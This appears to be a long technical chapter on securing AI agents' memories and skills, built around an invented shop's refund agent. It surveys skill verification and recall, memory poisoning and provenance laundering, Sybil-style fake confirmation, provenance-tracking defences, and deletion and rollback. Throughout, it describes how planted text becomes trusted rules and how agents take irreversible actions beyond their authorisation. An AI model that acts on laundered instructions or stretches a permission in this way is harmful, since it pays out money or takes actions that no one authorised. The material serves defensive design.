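Someone other than the author should read the skill before the agent uses it, including both the instructions and the scripts. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes recording the result as one of four levels:

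| Level | What someone has done |
|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within a stated list of actions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a set of adversarial tests |
| Formal | A tool has produced a proof, which a computer can check, that the skill stays within the list |

An unverified skill needs a person's approval for every action that can't be undone. A declared skill needs approval only for irreversible actions that aren't on its list. The proposal uses fixed levels because an agent might use arguments to raise a continuous score.

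Under this arrangement, if a reviewer wrongly vouches for the refund script and its list of allowed actions includes paying refunds, the script can pay them without approval. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill could carry a formal proof that it does only what its list allows, which the user's software could check without trusting the author. But a refund script that skips the receipt check could still pass, because paying refunds is on its list.

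Tests have to cover what the proof leaves out. Gaurav and colleagues require an agent to do a small trial run, for instance on five emails instead of five thousand, before it writes the final version of a skill. The agent can then see the structure of the returned data instead of guessing it. The shop should also test requests that the script must refuse, such as a refund with no receipt, and rerun all the tests when the script, the model or an outside service changes.

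### Fixed versions, limits and recall

After review, the shop should keep using the version that passed until it approves another. All 163 skills in the scientific library have version numbers, but those aren't enough to guarantee this, because an author can change a file without changing the number. Recording the hash of the approved package solves that problem. But a shop that stays on one version won't receive security fixes automatically, so someone has to follow new releases.

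The next control limits which tools and files a skill can use. In the scientific library, 100 of the 163 skills declare the tools they need, but 94 of those list a shell, which can run almost any command and so hardly limits the skill. The shop's refund script needs much less. It could have access to one order record and one payment function, with a rule that it can never refund more than the customer paid. That rule belongs in the payment function, where a faulty script can't remove it. It would have stopped the £3,000 refund, provided the function compared the amounts in the same unit.

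Finally, the shop needs a way to retire skills it no longer uses and recall ones that turn out to be harmful. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, gives each skill a signed credential with an expiry date. An agent checks that the credential hasn't expired and isn't on a list of revoked credentials before it relies on another agent's skill.

Removing a skill from a marketplace is only the first step in a recall, because copies remain on the computers of people who installed it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports that attackers also republish malicious skills under new names and accounts. Blocking the old name would miss the republished versions, and blocking the hash would miss any copy with even one changed character. A recall may also have to cover skills that an agent developed from the harmful one, which the later section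 on deletion discusses.

### A faulty update to the refund script

Suppose version 1.0 of the shop's script can read PDF receipts but stops with an error when a customer uploads a photo. On May 4, an employee releases version 1.1, which skips the receipt check if it can't read the file. The employee signs the update, a colleague reviews it, and it passes tests with a PDF and a photo of a genuine receipt, but nobody tests it with a blank image.

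| Upload | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF of the right receipt | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Photo of the right receipt | Stops with an error | Pays | Asks an employee |
| Blank image | Stops with an error | Pays | Asks an employee |

On May 6, someone notices that the shop refunded a customer who had uploaded a blank image. The shop blocks version 1.1 on every agent that has a copy, including agents in the middle of a task. It restores version 1.0 using the recorded hash and reruns the tests, adding one for the blank image. Customers who upload photos have the old problem again, but the script no longer issues refunds without a receipt. The shop can then prepare version 1.2, which passes unreadable files to an employee.

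The shop also has to find the refunds that version 1.1 paid by mistake, so it needs a log of which version handled each refund. It can then check the files those customers uploaded, and mark the tickets for the mistaken refunds so that the agent doesn't copy them.

Restoring version 1.0 could have been more dangerous if the shop had found the fault later. Suppose the payment company had switched from pence to pounds on May 11, and an employee had corrected version 1.1 to match. Restoring version 1.0 on May 12 would bring back the receipt check, but also the old unit, so a £30 refund would become £3,000. An earlier version is safe to restore only if it works with the services the shop uses now, so the shop should test it with them first.

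### Procedures in the weights

An agent's developer can also teach it a procedure by fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples. Sumers and colleagues describe a game-playing agent, XTX, that periodically fine-tuned a small model on its best games. A shop could do the same with its successful refunds, and its agent might then handle returns without loading a script or instructions.

Most of the controls above can't act on a procedure in the weights because it isn't a separate item. Leung and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not make a procedure inspectable or modular. The shop could keep a list of the training examples, but it couldn't identify which weights encode the receipt check or which example produced them. It could sign the whole model file, but the signature wouldn't certify any one procedure in it.

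Versioning still works, but only for the model as a whole. If fine-tuning has taught the agent to skip receipts, the shop can restore the previous weights, but would also lose everything useful the agent learned in the same training. A recall has the same difficulty, because there is no single skill to remove.

The shop can still test the fine-tuned agent and limit its tools, because both controls apply to what the agent does. It can give the agent a blank image and see whether it tries to pay. The payment function can block any refund that lacks a record of a checked receipt, wherever the agent learned to request refunds. But tests can miss rare situations, and nobody can find the missed cases by reading the weights.

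The weights also affect skills written as text, because the model has to interpret them. *Towards an Agent Operating System* cites a study in which using a skill with a model it didn't suit reduced task performance by 15%. The agent's behaviour can therefore change with the model even if the refund instructions stay the same. If the shop rents its model from a provider, it should ask for a fixed model version too, and retest its skills before the provider withdraws that version.

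## How cases become facts and skills, and how their origin is lost

Agents write many of their own facts and skills from records of past cases. Engineers call this promotion because it turns records into a more general or more authoritative type. Promotion lets an agent learn from a thousand tickets without rereading them, but it can also turn a customer's remark into a rule.

### From a case to a rule

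Promotion usually takes four steps. The program selects some cases, such as last week's closed tickets. A language model summarises them. It then states what the summaries have in common, leaving out the particular customer, date or order. Finally, the program stores the statement as a fact, a preference or a skill, and that choice determines how later tasks will use it.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) follows two memories through this process in ALFWorld, a simulated household. A memory about using a desk lamp began as one concrete action, was confirmed in tasks with other objects, and became general knowledge that no longer listed those objects. In the same run, a memory of moving a remote control first recorded where the remote went, then shrank to an item in a list of finished tasks, and finally lost its details. Promotion should drop details like these, and losing them did no harm here because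 nobody had a reason to give the agent false information about household objects.

In the invented shop, it matters who said what. Here is how "refunds need no receipt" could move from a customer's message to a skill:

| Stage | Stored text | What a reader can tell about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "Refunds need no receipt" | A customer wrote it while asking for a refund |
| Ticket summary | Customer said refunds need no receipt. Agent paid. | A customer said it |
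| Weekly digest | Kettle refunds paid, no receipt needed. | Nothing |
| Policy note | Refunds need no receipt. | Nothing, and the heading suggests the shop |
| Skill | Find the order, then pay. | Nothing, and the claim itself is no longer visible |

The ticket summary is accurate and attributes the claim to the customer. The weekly digest leaves out "customer said", which saves a few words but makes the digest false.

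*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this authority collapse. Its benchmark uses pairs of histories. In one history, someone with the right to give a permission gave it, and in the other, nobody did. Authority has collapsed if both histories produce the same stored sentence, because a later reader can't tell which history the sentence came from. The failure appeared across models and memory systems and led to unauthorised tool calls. Labelling each memory with its predicted authority substantially reduced the failure and had little effect on ordinary tasks.

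An attacker can exploit this loss of origin. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can store text from a web page or email and later treat it as the user's own history, an earlier preference or a confirmed procedure.

### How often notes overstate a claim

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with their PASB benchmark in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. In each of its 1,600 tasks, a user makes a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat, and the agent then gets three neutral questions in a new session. Only the notes the agent chose to write carry over. In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends cataloguing everything. The agent saves this as a preference. When later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, it tells them to catalogue every item.

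In 38.8% of runs across sixteen models and two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% the note dropped the source. The table shows how often later answers still relied on the claim, as judged by a language model.

| Runs | Claim saved | Claim not saved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.1% | 35.6% |
| Later questions in a different domain | 43.4% | 17.8% |
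| Latest models in four families | 40.8% | 16.8% |
| Their predecessors | 75.9% | 47.3% |

Newer models rely on such claims less, but they still do so more than twice as often when they have saved one. The agents decided what to save, so the runs in the two columns may differ in other ways. For example, an agent that found a claim convincing might both save it and repeat it. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points.

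The agent OpenClaw saved 77% of claims worded as a procedure for future tasks but only 7% of those worded as a personal opinion. A customer's message is therefore more likely to be saved to memory if it says "always skip the receipt step for returns like mine" than if it says "I don't think receipts should matter".

Tests on one model, MiniMax-M3, compared several remedies. With Hermes, an instruction to treat every note as unverified reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3% to 27.8% when the later questions were in the same domain. Reliance fell to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct the note, and only to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation. A strong instruction against saving such claims reduced the share the agent saved from 22.8% to 14.2%.

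### Preferences that grow into permission

An accurately recorded preference can still cause harm if the agent applies it too widely. Someone clearing out old downloads may reasonably want the agent to stop asking about every file. If the agent saves "user dislikes confirmations", the note omits that the request was about old downloads.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) tests this without an attacker. An agent completes a harmless task that encourages a preference suited to that task, then starts a new session with either the original transcript or a note that the same model wrote. The new task is outside the preference's scope, such as changing a payment after a file clean-up. The researchers check whether the agent takes an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would reveal a problem, and compare it with an agent that has no memory. They found that memory can cause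 this behaviour. The program always loaded the memory automatically, so a retrieval error can't explain the result.

Similar problems occur outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found gradual drift from the agent's role or the user's wishes in 56 of 695 cases. Forty-three of these involved less autonomous systems, where the most common cause was something the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. The study treats drift as a failure to maintain authorisation, in which a permission stays available after its original conditions have changed and nobody renews or narrows it.

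Memory can also create a permission that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) traces such false permissions to two faults. The memory treats a restatement as a change in what is allowed, or it fails to store a real change, such as the withdrawal of a permission. In one test, a category from a company's business software made an unauthorised request look valid, although the category conferred no authority.

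A safer note would record the task, the kind of action and an end date: "When deleting files from the downloads folder this week, don't ask about each one." The program that makes payments should ignore this note.

### True cases that teach the wrong lesson

The selection of cases can mislead an agent even if every record is true and includes its source. Suppose ten tickets show the shop handling refunds correctly. In five, the agent paid at once because an employee had already seen the receipt in the store. In the other five, it asked for the receipt first. A program that keeps only the five immediate payments could produce the lesson "pay at once".

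*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models. One experiment changed which experiences the agent kept, but not the pool they came from or the number kept. Another used the same experiences and changed only the order in which the agent processed them. Both counted only questions the agent had answered correctly both without memory and with normally formed memory. On multiple-choice questions, the manipulated selection led to the wrong choice in 52.4% to 84.3% of cases, and the manipulated order in 37.1% to 95.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in both experiments and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest.

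Giving the agent the whole pool removed most of the damage from selection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then answered 96.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.8% when it had only the chosen subset. The effect of order was harder to avoid. On questions the same model had answered correctly after the normal order, it scored 42.1% after the harmful order and 77.5% after random orders, so shuffling the cases spoiled more than a fifth of its answers even without an attacker. The size of the effect depended on how the software updated its memory and on which case came last.

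These experiments show how sensitive the agents are to selection and order, but not how easily an outsider could control either in a real product. Someone who can open many chats at chosen times has some influence over both. Content filters offer little help. A keyword filter made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A-MemGuard, a defence that compares related memories, cut the success rate of harmful ordering from 56.8% to 21.4% but did not reduce that of harmful selection.

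### Counting cases before promoting them

A designer can require more evidence before a lesson gains influence. Roynard proposes three levels for behavioural lessons, which he keeps separate from facts. A lesson from a single episode is a prediction, which the agent can freely change. Support from three or more independent sessions makes it a stable "core" pattern. If it then lasts through ten or more consolidation cycles (runs of the job that reviews and rewrites the memory) without contradiction, it becomes an "anchor" that resists modification.

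Suppose a customer reports on June 1 that a kettle leaks because its lid seal is missing. The agent stores "check the lid seal first" as a prediction. After other customers report the same problem on June 4 and June 9, the prediction becomes a core pattern. If the shop consolidates the agent's memory every night and starts counting on June 9, the pattern becomes an anchor on June 19.

Roynard uses evidence because user approval is a poor guide to what should be promoted. For example, a shop that promoted whatever customers rated highly would soon promote refunds without receipts. He cites research in which models trained on human feedback endorsed users' behaviour 50% more than people did, and users rated flattering models 9% to 15% higher even after learning about the flattery.

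The thresholds are less well supported. Roynard calls them configurable and bases them on a finding that a fifth of a system's facts produced the same behaviour as all of them. That supports keeping fewer entries, but it doesn't show that three sessions or ten cycles are the right thresholds.

The last threshold is also easy to pass by accident. If an attacker makes the false receipt claim in three chats on one afternoon, it could become a core pattern that night. After ten more nights unchallenged, perhaps because no employee has seen it, it becomes an anchor. An employee who then tries to correct it would find it harder to change. It would be safer to count only cycles in which the agent used the lesson and someone checked the result, and to let the returns manager overrule any level.

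### One source posing as several

Three sessions are strong evidence only if they are independent. If each of three independent reports has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, the chance is still 10%.

Security researchers call one party posing as many a Sybil attack. Suppose the shop's memory has five items supporting "refunds need no receipt": two chats from one account, a chat from a new account that uses the same payment card, and two tickets for refunds that the agent paid because it had already accepted the rule. A simple count gives five pieces of evidence, but they all trace back to one customer. Honest customers can also make one source look like several, for example if three of them read the same mistaken blog post.

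To count independent origins, the program has to trace each item to its origin, merge items that share one and count what is left. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) sets out a strict version of this count for actions such as payments. Only trusted principals count, such as an internal register or a bank's confirmation service. Two principals are independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't draw on the same data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when an attacker controlled some of these principals.

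| Principals the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Simple count | Count that merges shared domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, in one domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, in separate domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two, in separate domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The program can merge two sources only if it has information about their connection. Two courier companies may look independent even though both buy their address data from a third.

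Under Louck's rule, even a thousand customers' chats do not count as confirmation. This suits decisions about whether to pay, but customers may be the only people who notice that a lid leaks. For such lessons, the shop could count how many separate verified purchases the reports come from, and use the result to suggest a diagnosis but not to authorise a refund.

### Keeping the parents of every item

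To count origins, a system needs a record of them that survives rewriting. This is usually a graph in which each stored item links to its parents, the items that went into it. Labels on spans of the context do a similar job within a single task, but these links have to remain attached after the program saves a summary. *BehaviorMem* (2026), which builds profiles of online shoppers, works up from single behaviours to patterns, themes and characteristics. Each level uses only the one below it as evidence, and the claims keep references to the original behaviour.

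Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add signatures and trust levels to such a graph. Each entry records its writer, its parents, a weight from 0 to 1 for each parent's influence, and a trust level. The writer signs all of this, so nobody can quietly relabel the entry later. A new entry c gets its trust level from its parents p:

trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

Higher levels are less safe. Level 0 is trusted, 1 is derived from trusted items, 2 is derived from untrusted items, and 3 is external. The bracket equals 1 if the parent's weight w exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a note draws on the manager's policy (level 0, weight 0.8) and a customer's message (level 3, weight 0.5). With τ = 0.3, both weights exceed the threshold, so the note gets level 3, even if it reads like policy.

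Before the agent takes a sensitive action, ordinary code checks the trust levels of the memories the action is based on. The code can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace a suspicious value, such as a payee, with one from a trusted source. The agent may still use untrusted notes to answer harmless questions.

A signature alone would not be enough. In one scripted test, an agent summarised an outside supplier's document and saved the summary under the user's signature. In the next session it retrieved only the summary, which contained an instruction to send an email. A system that checked only signatures found a valid one and sent the email, while MemLineage followed the summary's link back to the document and blocked the email. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the undefended agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, and the agent with MemLineage took it in none.

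The result depends on the weights. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which misses nothing the program recorded but marks many harmless notes as untrusted. Another method has a second model estimate each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou worked through a case in which the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting:

| Rewriting | Weight | Above 0.3? |
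|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.22 | No |

At the fifth rewriting, no parent counts any more, so MemLineage labels the entry as trusted by default. The shop's false rule was rewritten four times on its way to becoming a skill, so it would still have carried its warning, but one more summary would have removed it. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the warning through all five rewritings.

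### Authority that rewriting can't add

Louck objects to any defence that bases authority on an item's wording or on links that rewriting can break. He identifies three ways to launder a false item: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted items appear to confirm one another. His design, TMA-NM, fixes an item's authority by the channel it arrived through. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, and the agent's own notes may inform its answers. Outside text and anything derived from it can't support any action, however often the agent rewrites it.

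There are two ways for a value from outside text to be used in an action. Two independent trusted principals can confirm it, or the user can approve that exact action once, including the payee and the amount. (As with FIDES, a public returns desk would have to treat its customers as untrusted.)

Louck compared the design with simplified versions of other defences on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
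|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Links to parents, trusted if unclear | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The third row tests an imitation of MemLineage, not the system itself. When Louck made this defence refuse actions whose origin was unclear, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0% on a smaller set of models. Attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, and the defence also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

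TMA-NM's zeros follow largely from its design, because an item with no authority can't trigger an action. Louck used a computer to check every reachable state of a small model and proved that the rule is safe there if the origin labels are correct. But someone has to approve every legitimate action that relies on an outside value that lacks two trusted confirmations.

The shop can still learn from its customers under this rule if an employee endorses the lesson. The returns manager might read the tickets about leaking lids and adopt "check the lid seal first" as shop practice. The entry then has the manager's authority and keeps its links to the tickets. Confirmation fatigue is a risk here too if the manager has to approve two hundred lessons every Friday.

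### What a complete record misses

Lin and colleagues make provenance another of the requirements in Verifiable Memory Governance:

PV(Mₜ) := ∀m ∈ Mₜ, Queryable(m) ∧ LineageComplete(m)

An item is queryable if an authorised auditor can look up the provenance record for its current version. Its lineage is complete if the record identifies the original writes and every parent version that the system's stated rules for summarising and merging require. An auditor can't judge completeness from the record alone, because a missing parent leaves no visible gap. Lin and colleagues therefore compare records with controlled runs in which the tester knows every input.

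The shop's false rule could meet this condition. An employee could follow its record back through the digest and the ticket to the customer's message, and so find the cause of a wrongful refund. But the condition doesn't require the rule to be true, and it doesn't stop the agent from using the rule.

If the program never recorded a parent, nothing later can reliably restore it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that what an agent records at the start limits everything it can do with the memory afterwards. When Ouyang and Hou tested a note whose untrusted parent was missing from the record, MemLineage trusted the note and allowed the harmful action. A stricter setting, which refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents, stopped the attack but also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had written directly.

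The graph also leaves out cases that the program considered and dropped. In the MemForm selection experiment, every parent of the bad lesson was a genuine record, so neither MemLineage nor TMA-NM would have had an untrusted ancestor to find. To investigate such a lesson, the shop would need a log of the whole pool and the order in which the agent processed it.

False statements from trusted sources are also accepted. If the returns manager types 41 days instead of 14, every summary and skill built on that entry gets the same trust as the manager. TMA-NM requires two confirmations only when a value comes from an untrusted source, so it would not require them here. A trusted tool that an attacker has taken over causes the same problem.

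Finally, Louck's design controls the agent's actions but not its ordinary answers. The agent could still retrieve the false rule and tell a customer that refunds need no receipt. The payment check would later block the refund, but by then the customer may have thrown the receipt away.

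## Deleting and rolling back memories that others were built from

Suppose Ben asks the invented shop to delete the ticket about his leaking kettle, in which he mentioned that he was in hospital until Friday. An employee deletes it. By then, the shop's software may have used the ticket to produce other items:

| What remains | What it may still hold |
|---|---|
| Weekly digest | A line about a replacement kettle sent to a hospital ward |
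| Search index | An embedding from which software can recover much of the ticket's text |
| Ben's customer profile | The fact that he is in hospital |
| Skill for unusual deliveries | Ben's ward, as an example |
| The courier agent's own memory | Ben's name and ward |
| Last night's backup | The whole ticket |
| Plan in progress | A visit to the ward on Thursday to collect the old kettle |

Deleting the ticket removes none of these. The shop has the same problem when it removes a harmful item, such as the false rule that refunds need no receipt, because the digests and skills built on the rule remain. In a survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability" and find that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve memories than on how they discard them or recover from bad ones.

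### Hiding, erasing and proving

Many memory systems "delete" an item by hiding it from search without erasing it from storage. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) gave the memory system Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for memories on those topics and deleted every match. Afterward, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files, partly because Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark in which users request deletion in ordinary language, also reports that deleted information could still be retrieved and extracted.

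Erasing an item is different again from proving that nobody can recover it. Lin and colleagues define the proof as verified forgetting, the last of the five requirements in Verifiable Memory Governance:

VF_ε(Mₜ) := ∀X ∈ 𝒳, Pr_{q∼Q_X}[Expose_X(q, F_X(Mₜ)) = 1] ≤ ε

𝒳 is the set of items to delete, and F_X is the operation that deletes item X from the memory Mₜ. After the deletion, a tester draws a question or series of questions from a stated collection Q_X. Expose_X equals 1 if the answers reveal the deleted content. The condition holds if the probability that Expose_X equals 1 is at most ε for every item in 𝒳. The tester has to fix ε before starting.

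Suppose the shop sets ε at 1%. A hundred questions without a leak would be weak evidence, because a system that leaks on 1% of questions would pass that test 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It takes about 300 independent questions without a leak to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The result applies only to the kind of access the tester had. Questions typed into the chat can't show whether someone with last night's backup could read the ticket. Lin and colleagues also require a check before the deletion that the agent can reveal the item, since an agent that never stored the ticket would pass every question.

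### What testers recover after a deletion

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an invented secret, combined its records into a summary, and then deleted the original record. A second agent, the control, went through the same steps but never received the secret. When asked one direct question, the first agent revealed the secret in 136 of 200 cases and the second in none, so the first agent wasn't guessing.

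The summary joined the records word for word, so this part of the test mainly confirms that a model can read a surviving copy. In 50 of the 64 failures, the secret had been split among several records, but split secrets are not necessarily safe. In a separate experiment, the memory held labelled parts of a secret and the agent had the rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases, although the complete text no longer appeared anywhere.

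A badly designed test can also make a deletion look successful. In one version, the instructions asked for the answer in a field that the scoring program didn't read. The program recorded no leaks from two of the models, Mistral and Phi-3, but the secret appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104.

Some information survives deletion because other records imply it. The shop might still have a note that the courier left Ben's parcel at a nurses' desk, and another that Ben postponed a collection until he could walk again. Neither note came from the deleted ticket, so an employee couldn't find them by tracing what was derived from it.

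Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested 456 secrets of this kind, hidden in invented conversations that averaged 2,893 messages. For each secret, they marked the messages that state it and every minimal combination of other messages that implies it, about 16 combinations on average. A deletion X succeeds if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S ∈ 𝒮

D is the set of messages that state the secret, and 𝒮 contains the combinations of messages that imply it. Deletion must remove all of D and at least one message from each combination in 𝒮. On average, removing three well-chosen messages was enough to break all the combinations.

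The researchers measured recovery in two ways. For native recovery, the agent searched its own memory for the answer. For residual recovery, the same model received every surviving item that came from the relevant messages. These are the results for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a memory that stores each message separately:

| What the program deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
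|---|---|---|
| Messages stating the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Those and the ten closest search results | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Those and ten messages a language model chose from the closest twenty | 10.3% | 44.3% |

Residual recovery after the last method ranged from 39% to 76% across five memory designs and four models, though someone who only asked the agent questions would conclude that the method had nearly worked. The twenty candidates contained only about half of the relevant messages, because other messages resembled the deletion request more closely. Messages that the clean-up search misses are often also hard to find when someone later asks a question, so they remain unnoticed until a different search finds them.

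Residual recovery measures what a reader can work out when given the right items, which is more than most attackers would have. The test also used only secrets designed to be inferable, so the figures don't show how often real conversations contain enough clues to infer one. A shop that deletes Ben's ticket can reasonably promise to remove everything made from it, but it shouldn't promise that nobody could work out that he was in hospital.

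### How far one deletion reaches

The program can find derived items if it has recorded their parents. When Saleh and colleagues used a complete record to remove or rebuild every summary that drew on the deleted source, nobody recovered the secret in the tested settings. Deciding what counts as a parent is the difficult part.

Ameur and colleagues count everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. They reason that the new text can depend only on that context, the model's weights and chance. If the deleted message wasn't in the context, directly or through an earlier memory, it can't have influenced the text. They also tried a narrower rule that counted only the three context items closest in meaning to the new memory.

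Their system, LinEra, uses these links to encrypt the memory. An original message has a key F(S, t), which the program computes from a secret S and the message's label t. The key of a derived item d also depends on the keys of its parents p₁ to pₘ:

k_d = H(k_p₁ ∥ … ∥ k_pₘ ∥ F(S, t_d))

H is a function that nobody can practically reverse, and ∥ joins the inputs. To delete Ben's ticket, the program alters S so that it can no longer produce that ticket's key. The digest's key depends on the ticket's, so the digest becomes unreadable too, as does any skill written from the digest. The program doesn't have to find the copies, and this works even on encrypted copies in backups that nobody can edit.

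To test this, the researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memories. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and the current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own independent key, and none with LinEra. Under the narrower rule for parents, the attacker still learned the topic of 13 secrets.

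The wider rule also deletes memories that merely had the deleted message in their context. The researchers compared memories written from whole sessions with those written from windows of four messages. They deleted random messages and scored the agent only on questions whose evidence had survived. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

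| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Derived memories erased by forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| F1 before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 after also rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Derived memories erased by forgetting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| F1 after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |

A simple estimate explains the second column. If the shop forgets a random share p of turns, each turn survives with probability 1 − p. A memory written from w turns survives only if all of them do, so the expected share of erased memories is

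1 − (1 − p)ʷ

For a four-turn window and p = 0.01, the formula gives 3.9%, almost exactly the measured figure. The sessions averaged about 22 turns, for which it gives 20%, far below 73.0%.

The session figure is so high because the model read more than the session. Before writing, it was also given the three most similar earlier memories, which other sessions had produced using still older memories. All of their sources count as ancestors, so the average derived memory depended on 181.5 turns, more than eight sessions' worth. Putting that average into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because early memories have far fewer ancestors than late ones. Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory's own number of ancestors and got an average of 77.2%, reasonably close to the result. For an earlier run with a smaller model, they calculated that forgetting 1% would have erased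 18.9% if only the turns of each session had been used, which is close to the simple estimate.

Small windows therefore look like the better design, and they also gave better answers before any deletion. But some lessons need many cases. If the shop concludes from 200 tickets that its kettles have a faulty lid seal, and later deletes a random 1% of its tickets, it has an 87% chance of losing the lesson. It would then have to derive the lesson again from the remaining tickets. In the experiment, rewriting the memories of 169 affected sessions took only 19 minutes on one graphics processor. Real deletion requests also aren't random. A customer who asks the shop to delete everything may remove many turns from a few sessions.

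LinEra also can't erase a secret that someone repeated in another message, or a copy that left the system before the deletion. Ben's ward would remain in the courier agent's memory unless that agent used the same scheme.

### Skills whose sources are gone

An agent can also build new skills from harmful ones. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote skills from its completed tasks over five rounds, with its earlier skills in context each time. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks rose to 62.3% in the third round, when it had 105 skills, then fell to 50.0% in the fifth, when it had 179.

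Removing the eight skills that had caused the most identifiable harm recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Removing their descendants as well recovered another 5.0 points, but 5.6 points remained lost. In one case, a flawed skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had influenced two later skills, which still caused failures on four of seven related tasks after the original was removed.

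With only 50 tasks, a difference of 1.7 points could be due to chance. Shang and colleagues also overstate the damage when they call it irreversible. The model's weights never changed, so restoring the 105 skills saved after the third round should bring back roughly that round's score. The agent would lose the 74 skills added since, including any useful ones. Their preferred remedy is to test each skill, alone and in combination, before the agent can use it. An agent with that check reached 72% with only 37 skills.

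Deleting a source can also leave a good skill without support. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans et al., 2026) describes how Zep Agent Skills, a commercial service, handles this. Each field of a skill cites the recorded events that support it. When someone deletes a record or event, the service immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable to agents, then schedules a repair. A later job removes the deleted content.

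Withdrawing the skill first is sensible because an agent could otherwise use it during the repair, which may take time. But a citation identifies only the evidence for a claim, and the model may also have read other records when it wrote the skill. LinEra's narrower rule had a similar gap and missed some secrets. Zep reduces the risk by replacing names and other specifics with placeholders and scanning the result. Chalef and colleagues measured how much the skills improved task performance but did not test whether deleted content could be recovered from them.

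### Restoring the whole memory

Deletion removes an item and its effects, whereas rollback returns the memory to an earlier state. The simplest way to support rollback is to save copies of everything. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a full copy each time the agent writes to its long-term memory. It also keeps an append-only log of the changes and a short description of each version. A user can ask in plain language to undo a change, and the program searches the descriptions for the right version. After the rollback, the agent can read only the restored state, so it answers as if the later updates had never happened.

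Restoring a complete copy of the memory is useful when nobody knows which items are bad, but it also discards every good memory written since that copy was saved. Keeping complete copies also makes deletion harder. If Ben's ticket enters the memory at version 100 and the current version is 500, the ticket may be in 401 saved copies. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new attack surface. An attacker who could trigger a rollback might bring back a rule that the shop had corrected, so the shop should let only certain employees roll back the memory.

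Lin and colleagues' condition for rollback takes later deletions into account:

RB(Mₜ) := ∀t₀ ∈ 𝒯ₜ, L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(M_t₀))

𝒯ₜ is the set of earlier points the shop may return to, and L is the live memory the agent uses. The function Pₜ removes whatever today's deletion and access rules exclude, so the restored memory needs to match the old one only after this filtering.

Suppose the shop saves its memory on June 1, and the false rule about receipts enters on June 5. On June 10 the shop deletes Ben's ticket, and on June 12 an employee leaves the returns team and loses access to its records. The shop discovers the false rule on June 15 and restores the June 1 copy. This removes the rule, but without Pₜ it would also bring back Ben's ticket and let the former team member read it again. Besides keeping the ticket deleted and the employee locked out, the filter has to remove the June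 1 digest that mentions Ben or rewrite it without him.

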